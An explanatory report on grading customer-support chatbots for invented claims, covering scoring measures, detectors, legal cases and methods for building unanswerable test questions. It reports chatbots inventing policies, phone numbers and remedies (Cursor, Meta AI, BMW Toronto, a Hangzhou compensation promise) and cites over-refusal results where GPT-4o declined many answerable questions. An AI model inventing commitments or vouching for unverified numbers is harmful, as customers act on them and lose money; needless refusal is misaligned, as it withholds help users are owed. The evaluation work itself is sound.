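When no sentence in the context matches a claim, graders must decide whether the context implies it. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *FECT* at Cresta, whose software analyses contact-centre conversations. The claims they studied are one-sentence findings for managers, not replies to customers. For example, the software might report that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a specific dentist, although the customer never explicitly gave that reason.

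Without a guideline, two annotators agreed little on which claims were factual. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then wrote a guideline that breaks each claim into small parts and separates concrete words, such as "dentist", from interpretations, such as "chose". Annotators also check the relation between the parts separately, such as whether the dentist was the reason for the choice. A claim passes only if every part does. Graders need the same relation check to catch a chatbot that attaches a guarantee to the wrong kettle.

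With the guideline, kappa rose to 0.58. It reached 0.82 after the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers removed the claims that remained ambiguous, which were about customers' feelings or the reasons for their actions. Part of the improvement came from leaving out the hardest cases, which a company grading live replies can't do. However, companies can often rewrite their own documents to remove ambiguity. If graders disagree about whether "Returns are accepted" implies a refund, the kettle shop can state in its prompt whether customers get their money back.

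The published dataset has 410 synthetic conversations with one claim each, and 345 of the claims are factual and 65 are not. Shin and colleagues ran 17 models on it with four prompts. OpenAI's o1 had the best result, an F1 score of 0.86, using the full guideline and written reasoning. F1 combines precision and recall, so a high score requires few false alarms and few missed errors. Compared with a basic prompt that also asked for reasoning, the guideline raised o1's recall from 0.70 to 0.83 and lowered its precision from 0.94 to 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the guideline. The researchers had adjusted the guideline prompt only for o1, and newer models have replaced both models, so a company should test a step-by-step prompt on its own judge before adopting it.

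The guideline is also too lenient for promises. Its prompt includes the inference that a customer who asks about filing a complaint after discussing a slow delivery must have been annoyed. That inference is fair in a call summary, but it relies on how people usually behave. A grader who relied on how shops usually behave would accept the claim that the kettle shop replaces cracked kettles.

### Three ways to combine the labels

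Let *n* be the number of claims in a reply and *s* the number that the supplied context supports. Three measures are in common use:

- **Share of claims supported** = *s* / *n*
- **Any-unsupported-claim verdict:** pass if *s* = *n*, fail if *s* < *n*
- **Unsupported claims per turn** = the sum of (*n* − *s*) over the chatbot's replies in a conversation, divided by the number of those replies

FActScore made the share a popular measure. In the *FBS* (2026) version, claims that the judge labels "unclear" count towards *n* but not *s*. The verdict is the strict rule, which Jacovi and colleagues also use for their leaderboard.

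Suppose a customer writes to the kettle shop, "My kettle arrived cracked. What will you do, and what number can I ring?" The chatbot replies:

> I'm sorry to hear that. You can return a kettle within 30 days, and you'll need your receipt. You can get help at help@example.com, which is available on weekdays. We'll send you a free replacement, and you can also ring us on 01632 960017. Is there anything else I can help with?

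The first and last sentences assert nothing. The rest contains six claims.

| Claim | Passage in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return a kettle within 30 days | Returns rule | Supported |
| The customer will need a receipt | Returns rule | Supported |
| The customer can get help at help@example.com | Contact line | Supported |
| Help is available on weekdays | Contact line | Supported |
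| The shop will send a free replacement | None | Not found |
| The customer can ring 01632 960017 | None | Not found |

Four of the reply's six claims are supported, or 67 per cent. The verdict is a fail, and the reply has two unsupported claims in one turn. Small changes to the reply affect these measures differently.

| Version of the reply | Share supported | Verdict | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
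| As written | 4 of 6 (67%) | Fail | 2 |
| With six more supported claims | 10 of 12 (83%) | Fail | 2 |
| Phone number only | 0 of 1 (0%) | Fail | 1 |
| Without the replacement and phone number | 4 of 4 (100%) | Pass | 0 |

Padding the reply with true statements raises its share of supported claims from 67 to 83 per cent, although the customer still expects a replacement that the shop won't send. The reply with only a phone number has the lowest share, even though it contains fewer invented claims. The share also depends on how the reply is split into claims. If the grader treats the returns rule as one claim instead of two, the original reply's share drops to 3 of 5, or 60 per cent.

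Padding can distort more elaborate scores too. Oukelmoun and colleagues score each claim by taking the strongest support for it in any passage and subtracting the strongest contradiction. If any claim scores zero or less, the reply fails. Otherwise, the system takes the geometric mean of the scores, subtracts it from 1 and flags the reply if the result is above 0.5. A claim that no passage mentions scores close to zero, often slightly above it. Suppose an invented phone number scores 0.02 and every supported claim scores 0.9. The result is 0.52 with five supported claims, so the system flags the reply, but it falls to 0.38 with nine, so the reply passes.

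The score for a set of replies also depends on how it is averaged. If one reply has 20 supported claims and another has two unsupported ones, pooling all the claims gives a supported share of 91 per cent, while averaging the two replies' shares gives 50 per cent. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) averages over examples so that a long response doesn't count for more because it has more claims. It also extracts at most eight claims from each response. A strict grader shouldn't copy that limit, because the ninth claim could be the invented one.

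Padding doesn't affect the verdict, but the verdict is the same for a reply with one small invention as for a reply with six serious ones. The checker's mistakes can also change the verdict, especially for long replies. If a checker wrongly flags 2 per cent of supported claims, independently of one another, it will fail about 10 per cent of faultless replies with five claims and 33 per cent of those with 20. A person should therefore review a sample of failures before the company compares a chatbot that gives long replies with one that gives short ones.

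The number of unsupported claims per turn shows how much a chatbot invents. Adding true statements to a reply doesn't change this rate, but sending extra replies without unsupported claims lowers it. Two invented claims in a four-reply conversation give a rate of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 if the chatbot also sends four messages like "One moment, please". *TEA-Bench* deals with empty replies by reporting two figures. With tools, the model Qwen3-Next-80B hallucinated in 41 per cent of all its replies, but 58 per cent of its factual content was hallucinated. The first figure is lower partly because about three in ten of its replies made no factual claims.

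For the kettle shop, a reply should pass or fail based on the verdict, and the number of unsupported claims can show which failures need the most work. The share adds little to these two measures and is the easiest of the three to inflate.

### Expedia's scale from 1 to 5

Jing and colleagues had judge models rate a whole text on a single scale from 1 to 5. A text gets 5 if the source supports everything in it, 4 if it has one minor unverifiable item that wouldn't harm the reader's experience, and 3 if it has several such items. It gets 2 if some of the unsupported information is inaccurate and would harm the reader's experience, and 1 if most or all of the text consists of such information.

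To test the scale, the researchers took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-support conversations and replaced the sentences one at a time. In one version, the new sentences contradicted the source. In the other, they kept the original content and added an outside fact, such as a comparison between the price of a booking and that of an iPhone 14. GPT-4's average scores were as follows.

| Altered sentences | Contradictions | Additions |
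|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 of 5 | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The scores fall steadily, so the scale measures how much of a text is unsupported. But a summary with one invented addition still averages above 4, which the rubric defines as "very accurate", while every altered summary would fail under the strict rule. The researchers attribute this leniency to the rubric, which allows unverifiable information if it does no harm. The leniency matters for the kettle shop because additions are its main risk.

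An average on this scale is also hard to interpret, because it combines how much is unsupported with how much it matters. A score of about 4.1 could mean that nearly every reply contains one trivial addition, or that 78 replies in 100 are perfect and the other 22 are almost entirely false.

GPT-4 graded more strictly when asked for reasons. Summaries with additions in all five sentences averaged 1.29 when it gave reasons and 2.16 when it gave only a number. Even with reasons, it gave the lowest score to 6.8 per cent of 1,393 correct sentences, mainly because they left out other parts of the conversation. A claim-by-claim check avoids that error because it grades only the claims that are present.

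## Why invented phone numbers, policies and remedies count as failures

Under the strict rule, a reply fails if it makes any unsupported claim, but some of these claims do much more harm than others. Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot tells a customer that the shop packs its kettles in recycled cardboard. The prompt doesn't mention packaging, so the reply fails, but the customer is unlikely to act on it. Another customer reads "We'll send you a free replacement" and puts the cracked kettle in the bin. The shop gives refunds for cracked kettles but never replacements, so this customer won't get a new kettle and no longer has the old one to return.

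People usually contact support to find out what to do next, so they act on the phone numbers, policies and remedies in the reply. They can't check these details from the chat because they never see the prompt, and the quickest way for them to test an invented phone number is to call it.

The reply also looks like the company's own word because it appears in the shop's chat window, under the shop's name, and uses "we". *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, argues that customers can reasonably rely on a chatbot with a branded interface and an official service role. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) similarly argues that invented policies look genuine when they come through a company's own support channel.

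### Customers who believed the chatbot

In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. According to eWeek, one user wrote to customer support and received an email from a chatbot called "Sam", which invented a security policy, saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription".

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions as the news spread, but gives no figure. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. The invented policy made that bug harder to find, because a customer who believed the email would think the logouts were intentional and have no reason to report them.

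In another case, a man searching for Facebook's customer support found a phone number through Google. To check it, he pasted it into the Meta AI chatbot in Facebook Messenger and asked whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot replied that it was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" and that Meta listed it as a contact. The number belonged to a scammer, who got the man to download an app during the call. Willison (2024) concludes in *Man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer support* that misunderstandings like this are inevitable however many disclaimers a company adds.

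### Strict rules for contact details

*HalluDetect* has detailed rules for grading such inventions. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay developed them for a chatbot that helps consumers with complaints against companies. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Legal experts from the National Law School of India University held 115 conversations with it and marked the hallucinations. A typical conversation had about seven turns and four hallucinations.

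Human evaluators are instructed to flag any phone number, email address or physical address that isn't in the context, even if it is correct. Contact details the user supplied count as context. The exemption for the national consumer helpline also covers UMANG, a government app.

Evaluators can be more lenient about advice because the instructions let them judge it using general knowledge and common sense. "I recommend seeking a lawyer" passes without any support in the documents. "You must seek a lawyer" fails if, according to the documents, the consumer can settle the matter without one. Advice is treated differently from phone numbers because common sense can justify seeing a lawyer but cannot supply a phone number.

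The researchers also built an automatic detector. It first retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot used. This reduces false alarms, but a claim can then pass because of a passage the chatbot never saw. The detector then summarises the earlier conversation, and a language model lists the suspected hallucinations. A second prompt removes mistaken entries and scores the rest from 1 to 5 for severity. The detector discards anything below 4 and merges the remaining entries into a list for the whole conversation.

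In one example, a user asks whether Tripura, a state in north-east India, has any consumer courts. The chatbot replies that there is a state commission in Agartala, gives two phone numbers for it, mentions the national helpline and offers to help draft a complaint. The first prompt flags three parts of the reply.

| Flagged text | Reason for the score | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phone numbers for the commission | Wrong numbers could directly confuse or harm the user | 5 | Kept |
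| The state commission in Agartala | The user could try to deal with a body that doesn't exist | 4 | Kept |
| The offer of further help | It is polite and contains no factual misinformation | 1 | Discarded |

These scores depend on what would happen if a claim were wrong. Tripura very probably has a state commission in Agartala, its capital, because Indian consumer law provides for commissions at state level. The detector doesn't need to verify this, since the retrieved documents don't mention the commission and a mistake about it could send the user to the wrong place.

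On the researchers' scale, a 1 is a slip in phrasing and a 3 is an incomplete explanation that still points the user in the right direction. A 4 is a serious error, such as an incorrect limit on compensation. A 5 is an invented legal process, or any organisation name, address or phone number that appears in neither the documents nor the conversation. By that definition, the commission in Agartala should have scored 5.

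The scale also gives a 4 to a slightly incorrect phone number, although a number with one wrong digit is as useless to the customer as a wholly invented one. Neither inconsistency changes the final list, because the detector keeps both 4s and 5s, but both would matter to a company that used the scores to decide which failures to fix first. The study's human evaluators did not check the scores, because they were instructed to ignore them and judge only whether each flagged statement was a hallucination.

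### Why two other detectors flagged too much

The researchers compared their detector with two existing ones, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, on the 115 conversations.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| *HalluDetect* with Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| *HalluDetect* with GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

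Based on these figures, for every 100 real hallucinations, LettuceDetect would find 97 and raise about 220 false alarms. The new detector with GPT-4o mini would find 94 and raise about 80. Both estimates are rough because the researchers averaged precision and recall over conversations.

According to the researchers, the false alarms occur because the two existing detectors were designed for a single question and a factual answer, whereas support replies are full of suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. For example, when a customer wanted a tattoo parlour to pay their medical expenses, LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases in the reply and a question asking whether the customer had any evidence. A grader would avoid most of these errors by first setting aside text that contains no claims.

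The comparison probably makes the new detector look better than it is. Its prompts include the same exemptions that the human evaluators used, such as the one for the national helpline, but the existing detectors were not given them. According to the paper, annotators also used the new detector to flag hallucinations when they prepared the dataset. Even with these advantages, nearly half of its flags were wrong, so someone would need to review them before a company acted on them.

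Two of its errors involve contact details. In a draft legal notice, it wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the conversation. In another reply, it missed a street address for an Air India office in Bangalore, although the address was incorrect and absent from the documents. The researchers think it missed the address because the sentence was fluent and plausible, which would also lead a customer to believe it.

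A plain text search could have prevented both errors. A program can extract every phone number, email address and postcode from a reply and look for the same characters in the supplied context, ignoring spaces and punctuation. It would find no match for the invented office address, even if the sentence sounded natural. It would find the email address if it also searched the customer's messages.

The Meta AI case shows why the program must also record where it found each match. The scammer's number was in the customer's message, so a program that only searched for the number would pass it. The evaluators' instructions have the same weakness, because they tell evaluators to treat phone numbers from the customer as fact. A customer's message can support a statement such as "We'll reply to you at this address", but not a claim that a number is the company's help line.

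### Telling the chatbot not to invent

The same study tested whether changes to the chatbot would prevent these errors. The researchers ran 30 simulated conversations with each of five versions and counted hallucinations with their own detector.

The basic version produced 0.82 hallucinations per chatbot turn. A second version was instructed to give contact details only if they were in the context, and otherwise to say it didn't have them and suggest how the user could find them. It produced 0.77 per turn, but the number of conversations with at least one hallucination rose from 18 to 19.

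Checking the draft before sending it worked better. One version added an editing step told to remove unsupported information, and its rate fell to 0.45. Another broke the draft into facts and labelled each one true, false or unverifiable, but its rate was higher, at 0.59. Its final prompt corrects false statements but leaves unverifiable ones unchanged, so an invented phone number would normally stay in the reply. This may explain the higher rate. A company that adds a checking step should therefore make sure it removes unsupported claims as well as claims that the documents contradict.

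The version with the lowest rate, 0.42, used separate prompts for gathering information, giving advice and drafting documents, but it still hallucinated in 14 of its 30 conversations. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so these rates don't describe current chatbots. The detector's false alarms will also have inflated them.

### When a suggested remedy becomes a promise

The detector is much more lenient about remedies than about phone numbers. If the chatbot suggests a plausible action or remedy that is missing from the context, the detector should pass it unless the context contradicts it. But a false or fictional legal remedy scores 5.

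This distinction is reasonable for a consumer adviser. A user with a complaint wants ideas about what to try, and writing a formal letter is a sensible suggestion even if no retrieved document mentions it. The company still decides whether to pay. But if the chatbot invents a right to compensation, it misstates the law, and the user may waste months pursuing it.

The detector can't always use the context to tell a real remedy from an invented one, because both may be missing from it. It then has to judge whether the remedy sounds plausible, based on what it learned in training, so an ordinary-sounding invention is more likely to pass than a strange one. Plausibility is a poor test for a company's own chatbot, because the chatbot is most likely to invent ordinary-sounding remedies, and customers are most likely to believe them.

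The difference is clear in possible replies to the kettle shop's customer with the cracked kettle.

| Reply | Detector's rules | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| "You could email help@example.com and describe the damage." | Pass | Pass |
| "You could ask the team whether they offer replacements." | Pass | Pass |
| "We'll send you a free replacement." | Probably pass, as a plausible remedy | Fail |
| "The law entitles you to twice what you paid." | Fail, with a score of 5 | Fail |

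The first two replies only suggest something the customer can do, while "We'll send you a free replacement" commits the shop to sending a kettle. A grader can separate suggestions from commitments by asking who would have to carry out the remedy. If the company would, the offer needs support in the supplied context, even if most shops would make the same offer.

In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 for a 2021 BMW X3 and booked an appointment to complete the deal, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The offer was about $7,000 too high, and an employee later called to withdraw it, explaining that the chatbot had confused the customer's outstanding loan with the dealership's purchase price. The customer had not known that he was negotiating with AI, according to Carscoops. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster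 CBC contacted it.

A text search would probably not have caught this error, because $27,162.79 was a real figure that matched the customer's loan. As with the glass kettle's guarantee, the grader needs to check what the figure refers to.

### Who is responsible for an invention

The dealership's decision followed press attention, so it doesn't settle whether a company must honour what its chatbot says. Courts and tribunals have begun to answer related questions, starting with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

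After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that anyone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt booked two flights on that basis and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

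The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal rejected this, since the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

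This case may not be an example of AI hallucination, although people often cite it as one. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. If an employee had written the 90-day rule into a script, the chatbot was repeating its supplied context accurately. The strict rule would pass that reply, and the fault would be in the company's document. If a language model had the correct page and contradicted it, the strict rule would fail the reply, although Moffatt's loss was the same in both cases.

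A German case from 2026 fits the strict rule much better. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025, someone had asked Aesthetify's chatbot whether the company's two managing directors, who also work there as doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", neither of which is a recognised title. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

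Aesthetify said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and answers to common questions, which contained no false statements about the doctors' qualifications. The website did advertise some other doctors' specialist titles, so the chatbot may have attached their qualifications to the wrong people.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026, finding that the company had enough control over its chatbot to be responsible for the chatbot's statements. After receiving the complaint, Aesthetify had quickly added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court said a careful company would have expected patients to ask about qualifications and could have made the same changes before launch.

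Aesthetify also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles anyway. The court disagreed, finding that many consumers especially trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It reasoned that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted it. That is a reasonable inference about what the company expected, but weak evidence of how customers behave.

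The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment was not yet final in June. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new.

A Munich court took a similar view on 9 June 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams although none of the cited sources did so. Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court held that the summaries were Google's own statements. The case is less close to customer support because the false claims harmed their subjects rather than Google's customers.

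In June 2025, a user named Liang asked an AI chatbot for information about a university. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot invented a campus and insisted that it existed. When Liang produced evidence that it didn't, the chatbot replied that it would pay compensation if its content was wrong, and suggested that he sue. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) puts the promised amount at 100,000 yuan. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled in the developer's favour in January 2026.

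In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai summarises the court's three grounds. An AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the developer. The developer was not at fault, because it had warned about the chatbot's limits and taken steps to reduce hallucinations. Liang had not shown any actual harm. Neither side appealed, and Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

This ruling weakens any general claim that companies must honour whatever their chatbots promise. But Liang was using an AI developer's chatbot to ask about a university the developer didn't run, and he had already found the error when the chatbot offered compensation. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about the shop's own refunds has more reason to believe the answer and is less likely to discover a mistake in time. It is unclear whether the court would have ruled the same way in such a case.

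DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision on a similar case as of June 2026. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether the system caused it. The firm sees the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that courts will, in effect, hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, though neither decision came from a high-level court.

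These cases show that a company can't count on a disclaimer, or on a correct page elsewhere on its website, to protect it when its chatbot guesses wrong. They don't support failing a lucky guess, such as a phone number that happens to work, because they concern false statements.

### What customers think of inventions

Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and partner organisations surveyed 274 potential users of customer-service chatbots. They report in *LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025) that every type of hallucination they described could undermine users' trust, and that respondents objected most to wrong information that could have negative consequences for them. This supports giving invented phone numbers, policies and remedies more weight than harmless additions, although people may react differently to a real company than they do in a survey.

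Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, studied how people react to a chatbot that seems human, for example because it has a human name and a picture. In their online experiment, hallucinations made people less satisfied with the service, but the effect was weaker when the chatbot seemed more human. Seeming human also raised satisfaction directly. The researchers recommend that companies make their chatbots human-like.

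That recommendation is risky for a company whose chatbot still invents things. The chatbots at Cursor and BMW Toronto had human names, and the BMW customer believed he was dealing with a person. Some Cursor users complained about the lack of transparency as well as the false policy. A human-like design may make customers more forgiving, but a customer who relies on an invented refund loses just as much money.

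Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether customers relied on an invented answer. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, describes a review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision), which researchers often confuse. The man who asked Meta AI about the phone number was sceptical enough to check it, but he still relied on the answer.

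The kettle shop would have the same problem if it judged its chatbot by a satisfaction survey at the end of each chat. A customer who has just read "We'll send you a free replacement" would probably give a high rating, because they wouldn't find out the promise was false until the kettle failed to arrive.

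## Writing test questions the chatbot cannot answer

A grader can catch a chatbot inventing a phone number only if somebody asks the chatbot for one. Suppose the kettle shop tests two chatbots with 100 questions about returns, delivery times and the shop's email address. One chatbot answers only when the prompt supports the answer, and the other answers every question. Both could score 100 per cent, because the prompt contains the answers to all 100 questions.

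*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports this pattern in three commercial systems that answer from uploaded documents. The researchers gave each system the same 1,000 documents and asked it the same 1,000 factual questions three times. When the systems answered, they were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. CustomGPT.ai's system answered those anyway in 16.7 per cent of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2 per cent and Google's in 98.1 per cent. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and its lead over OpenAI is not statistically significant. Google's result is much too far from the others to be due to chance, although its system ran a smaller model than the company's best.

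Google's system answered in 53 of the 54 trials where it should have declined. Its answers were correct in 33 of those 53, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. As under the strict rule, Do Rosario and colleagues count even the correct answers as violations.

A test made only of unanswerable questions has the opposite fault, because a chatbot that declines everything gets full marks. *Orbit AI* (2026) includes 20 unanswerable questions in a set of 100 about a company's information. A Gemini 3.5 model with no access to the documents scored 22.5 per cent overall, and 20 of those points came from declining the unanswerable questions. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3 per cent of the cases where it should have, but also declined more than 60 per cent of the questions it could have answered, a fault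 called over-refusal.

Each unanswerable question therefore needs an answerable counterpart that differs from it as little as possible. One way is to keep the question and change the context, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle. Another is to keep the context and change the question. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) has 800 pairs of this kind, with both questions in a pair about the same paragraph. At the kettle shop, a tester could ask "What number can I ring?" with and without a phone number in the prompt, which shows whether the missing number caused the chatbot to decline. The tester could also leave the prompt alone and ask for the phone number and then the email address, which tests the prompt that the chatbot will use with customers.

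### Six kinds of gap

Support chatbots lack answers for different reasons, and a chatbot that handles one kind of gap well may handle another badly.

| Kind of gap | Question to the kettle shop | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing general fact | "Do your kettles have a guarantee?" | Nothing about guarantees |
| Missing customer record | "Has my kettle left the warehouse?" | Only the general delivery time |
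| No authority to decide | "I've lost my receipt. Can you make an exception?" | The receipt rule, but no power to waive it |
| False premise | "How many points will I get on my loyalty card?" | Nothing about loyalty cards, which the shop doesn't have |
| Partly covered question | "How long do I have to return a kettle, and who pays the postage?" | The 30 days, but nothing about postage |
| Similar fact nearby | "How long will my refund take?" | A delivery time of 3 to 5 working days |

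A large share of the test questions should depend on missing records, since these accounted for about half of the gaps at T-Tech. If the chatbot has tools, some questions should also involve a failed lookup. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tests support agents with customers who don't have their ID to hand and with verification tools that return an error. In one example, a customer without an ID asked to move on, and an agent running on GPT-4o agreed and offered to check for outages or discuss upgrades.

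A request that the rules forbid is different from one that the chatbot has no authority to decide. The chatbot can answer "Can I return a kettle without a receipt?" because the rules in the prompt require a receipt. It can't answer whether the shop will make an exception, because the owner decides that. T-Tech's chatbot can only look things up, so it hands over to human operators when a request needs more authority.

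Questions with a premise that the prompt contradicts also need to be separated from questions with a premise that it neither supports nor contradicts. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation systems, makes the same distinction. If a customer writes, "I have 60 days to return this, so can I wait until next month?", the prompt contradicts the premise and the chatbot can correct it. If a customer assumes that the shop has a loyalty card, the prompt doesn't show whether that is true. As with the phone line, the chatbot can say that it has no information about a loyalty card, but not that the shop doesn't have one.

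The refund question is difficult because "3 to 5 working days" sounds like an answer to it. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark for systems that store information about users, includes a similar trap in which the model has an essay about one person and is asked about another. A reply fails if it applies details from the essay to the other person.

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) has a broader list of unanswerable questions, which includes gibberish, unsafe requests, requests for pictures and underspecified questions such as "Is a pet allowed?" A support test can include a few of these, but the chatbot should usually answer an underspecified question by asking for the missing detail, since the documents may contain the answer once the customer says which hotel they mean.

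### Deleting the supporting passage

The simplest way to create a gap is to remove the answer from a case that has one.

1. Choose a question that the chatbot answers correctly from its documents. Muhamed and colleagues began with questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly, so that a later failure would be due to the change and not to a hard question.
2. Find every passage that states or implies the answer, including in the system prompt, tool descriptions and example conversations.
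3. Delete those passages and rebuild the search index.
4. Search what is left for the answer in other words, then have someone who hasn't seen the original try to answer the question from it.
5. Keep the original case as the answerable twin.

Step 4 matters because deleting a sentence may not remove the answer from every article. If the kettle shop deletes "Help is available on weekdays" but another article mentions that the office closes at weekends, the chatbot can still answer a question about Saturday. A search for the word "weekdays" would miss that article.

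Running a model on the shortened documents helps to find such leaks, but it can't settle whether an answer remains. *FaithRL* (2026) samples 32 lines of reasoning for each question produced by deletion as part of its filtering. If the original answer keeps coming back, a person should find out why. *SELD* (2026) reports how often this happens with MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. When models had answered a question correctly from the full documents, they gave the same answer to the unanswerable version 18 to 22 per cent of the time. According to *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), MuSiQue's creators made sure that none of the passages contained one of the required facts, so the models probably remembered the answer or guessed it from the remaining text.

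Deleting text can also leave visible damage, such as the heading "How to ring us" with nothing under it. A model may then decline to answer because the document looks broken, which doesn't show what it would do with a help page that never covered the subject. Removing the heading as well solves this.

### Swapping in a near-miss document

When a chatbot's knowledge base doesn't contain the answer, a real search usually returns something on a related subject rather than nothing. A tester can imitate this by replacing the passage that supports the answer with a related one. For example, the tester could replace a shop's article on the steel kettle's guarantee with the one on the glass kettle's guarantee, then ask about the steel kettle's.

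The documents that replace the ones containing the answer have to be closely related to the question. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five irrelevant documents with each question. Two models recognised more than 99 per cent of the questions as unanswerable, and GPT-5-nano recognised 94 per cent. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used documents on the right topic that lacked the necessary information, and the best of 13 models declined to answer only 42.7 per cent of the time. The studies tested different models, but the difference in results is so large that the choice of documents probably explains much of it.

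To verify a swap, a reviewer needs to read the whole replacement article. If the glass kettle's article contains the sentence "All our kettles have a two-year guarantee," the question is still answerable. The reviewer should also check that the article doesn't contradict others in the collection, because a question about conflicting documents is a different test.

Rewriting a passage by machine is quicker than finding a real near miss, but it introduces errors. *RAG-Stress* (2026) had six people check 1,000 passages edited to support a wrong answer. Only about 3 per cent still revealed the original answer, but 12 per cent failed at least one check, such as whether the passage read naturally. Muhamed and colleagues had several models produce edits and kept only those that every model approved. An expert still rejected about 7 per cent of a sample from their single-document test and 12 per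 cent from their multi-document test. Removing a necessary fact was one of the hardest edits for the models to get right.

If a chatbot answers 10 per cent of supposedly unanswerable questions and a tenth of the questions are faulty, it may have answered only the faulty ones. A person should reread every question that the chatbot answered before the company counts it as a failure. The model that checks the edits should not be the one that made them, because the models in the single-document test approved 91 per cent of their own edits and 82 per cent of other models' edits.

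### Collecting questions that staff had to handle

Taking test questions from real conversations avoids artificial wording. Stoianov and colleagues built their test set from 500 randomly chosen conversations that T-Tech's old bot had failed to complete and that a human operator had taken over. Before sending the conversations to outside models, they replaced names, contact details and other personal data with invented substitutes.

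An escalated question isn't necessarily unanswerable. T-Tech's new chatbot gave a text answer in 88.9 per cent of those conversations, and the judge model flagged only 8.6 per cent of the answers, so the chatbot's documents and tools must have been enough to answer many of the questions. Customers also ask for a human because they are angry or because the chatbot misunderstood them. For each conversation, the tester has to reconstruct what information was available to the chatbot at that moment and look for the answer there. Questions with an answer can become the answerable twins.

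Escalations also leave out some of the worst cases. A customer who believes an invented phone number has no reason to ask for a member of staff. The tester should therefore add some conversations that the chatbot closed by itself.

Natural examples may still be scarce. Of the 227 missing-information cases in the study by Miao and colleagues, only 12 occurred naturally in company logs, and the researchers constructed the other 215. They showed that their constructed contradictions between documents were about as hard as natural ones, but they did not compare constructed and natural cases of missing information.

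Test questions can also come from material outside the company. Peng and colleagues extract key phrases from a document collection, find recent news articles on the same subjects and have a model write a question and answer from each article. They then retrieve the most relevant passages from the original collection and check each one for an answer. This check can miss an answer if the search doesn't retrieve it. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections, covering all their categories of request, and judged 92 per cent to be valid. The kettle shop could take the questions answered on a larger retailer's help pages and remove those that its own prompt covers.

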